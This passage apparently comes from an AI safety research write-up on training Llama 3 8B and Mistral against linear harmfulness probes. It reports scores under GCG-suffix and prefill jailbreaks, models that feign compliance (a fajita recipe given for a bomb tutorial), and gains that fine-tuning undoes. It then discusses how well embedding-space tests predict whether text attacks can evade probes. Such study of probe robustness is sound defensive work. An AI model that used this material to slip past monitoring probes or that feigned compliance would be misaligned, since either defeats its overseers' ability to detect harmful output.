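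The table shows how harmful Llama's replies to 40 new requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The token attack appended a suffix found by GCG, and the prefill attack supplied the start of the model's reply.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Plain request | Token attack | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed (starting point) | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Original, with refusals | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
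| Trained against a frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Trained against an updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Trained against 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Training against 16 updated probes lowered Mistral's scores even more, from 0.73, 0.52 and 0.77 to 0.01 in all three tests.

The prefill results are the most impressive. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the reply, raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.59, probably because the model's safety training mostly affects those words. The probes scored every token, so training against them also discouraged harmful text later in the reply.

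The token attack provides much weaker evidence. It lowered the starting model's score from 0.76 to 0.34, so an attacker would have done better without the suffix. The attacks also were not aimed at lowering a probe's score, and the researchers say the attacks therefore cannot establish security.

Measured utility changed little. With 16 updated probes, Llama's score went from 61% to 62% on general knowledge, from 50% to 56% on school mathematics, and from 58% to 51% on following instructions. The last two tests had only 100 items each, so these changes could be due to chance. The researchers had also picked the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the starting model's average score, which ruled out a large drop in that average.

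The drawbacks of the training are clearer in what the models write. They almost never refuse openly. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies only appeared to comply, and a large share, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition or fragments. The models refused at most 6% of 250 harmless prompts, but that count would not include harmless prompts that received broken answers.

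New probes also still worked after training. The researchers fitted new linear probes to each trained model and tested them on 250 harmful and 250 harmless replies from a fixed dataset. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.89 before training, 0.90 after training against a linear probe, and 0.87 after training against the set of 16. The corresponding figures for Mistral were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85. In a separate experiment on honesty, training raised the share of honest answers under pressure from 47% to as much as 75% in Qwen3-14B. In the versions they checked, new probes still detected dishonest replies almost perfectly on examples like those in the training data.

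These AUROC figures are evidence against the worry that training against probes teaches a model to evade all probes. They don't show that the fresh probes would withstand an attack, since nobody attacked them. A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 can also have a high miss rate at the thresholds developers need. The safety gains were also fragile. After further training on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the Llama trained against 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama's stayed near 0.1. This is a problem for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model, though a customer who can only send text can't exploit it.

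### What a developer can conclude from a test

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some practical text attack defeats a probe, and then runs an embedding-space test. How much the result should change that estimate depends on how often the test's vector attack would succeed if such a text attack exists, and how often it would succeed if none does. The rates in the table's second and third columns are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

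| Embedding-space test | Vectors succeed if text would | Vectors succeed if text would not | Chance of a text attack after the probe passes | Chance of a text attack after the probe fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free vectors at every position | 95% | 80% | 20% | 54% |
| Small shifts around one wording | 30% | 20% | 47% | 60% |
| Small shifts around many rewrites | 70% | 40% | 33% | 64% |

When a test lets the attacker use any embedding vectors, a failure barely changes the estimate of whether text attacks would succeed, because the vectors would probably have succeeded either way. A pass would be much stronger evidence of protection, but the developer should rarely expect one. If the test allows only small shifts around the embeddings of one wording, a pass is easier to get but is almost no evidence of protection against text attacks. For example, after training on such shifts alone, Llama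 3 8B resisted GCG but remained vulnerable to every attack that rewrote the request.

Passing an embedding-space test is evidence of safety against text attacks only to the extent that the test covers the text attackers could send. If letting the vectors vary widely at every position and length is too demanding, the developer can, as in mixed training, start from many rewrites of each request, including stories, translations and changes of tense.

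The search also has to be strong enough to make a pass informative. A developer can check this by running it on a deliberately weak probe that text attacks are known to defeat. If the search can't defeat the weak probe, a pass on the real one is uninformative. Probes that use only their highest-scoring window need particular care because the gradient reflects only that window, so a simple search may stall where a better one would succeed.

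A probe's failure on an embedding-space test is weak evidence that a text-only attacker could evade it if the successful vectors lie far from any token and lose their effect when projected to tokens. The evidence is stronger if the vectors stay close to readable prompts that also score low. The developer can score those prompts directly, and any that evade the probe and still get a useful answer are text attacks. If none do, the next step is to run a token search and try a set of rewrites against the same probe, with the same requests and threshold.

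Failures on embedding-space tests may still help compare probes, but someone first has to repeat the experiment by Beyer and colleagues with probes in place of models. A developer could train about thirty probes on one model, varying the layer, the training examples and the way of combining tokens, and set them all to the same false positive rate. The developer would test each probe against embedding-space attacks, token-only attacks and rewritten requests. If the embedding-space results predict the text results no better than the miss rate on plain requests does, the developer can drop the embedding-space test and spend the time on more rewrites.
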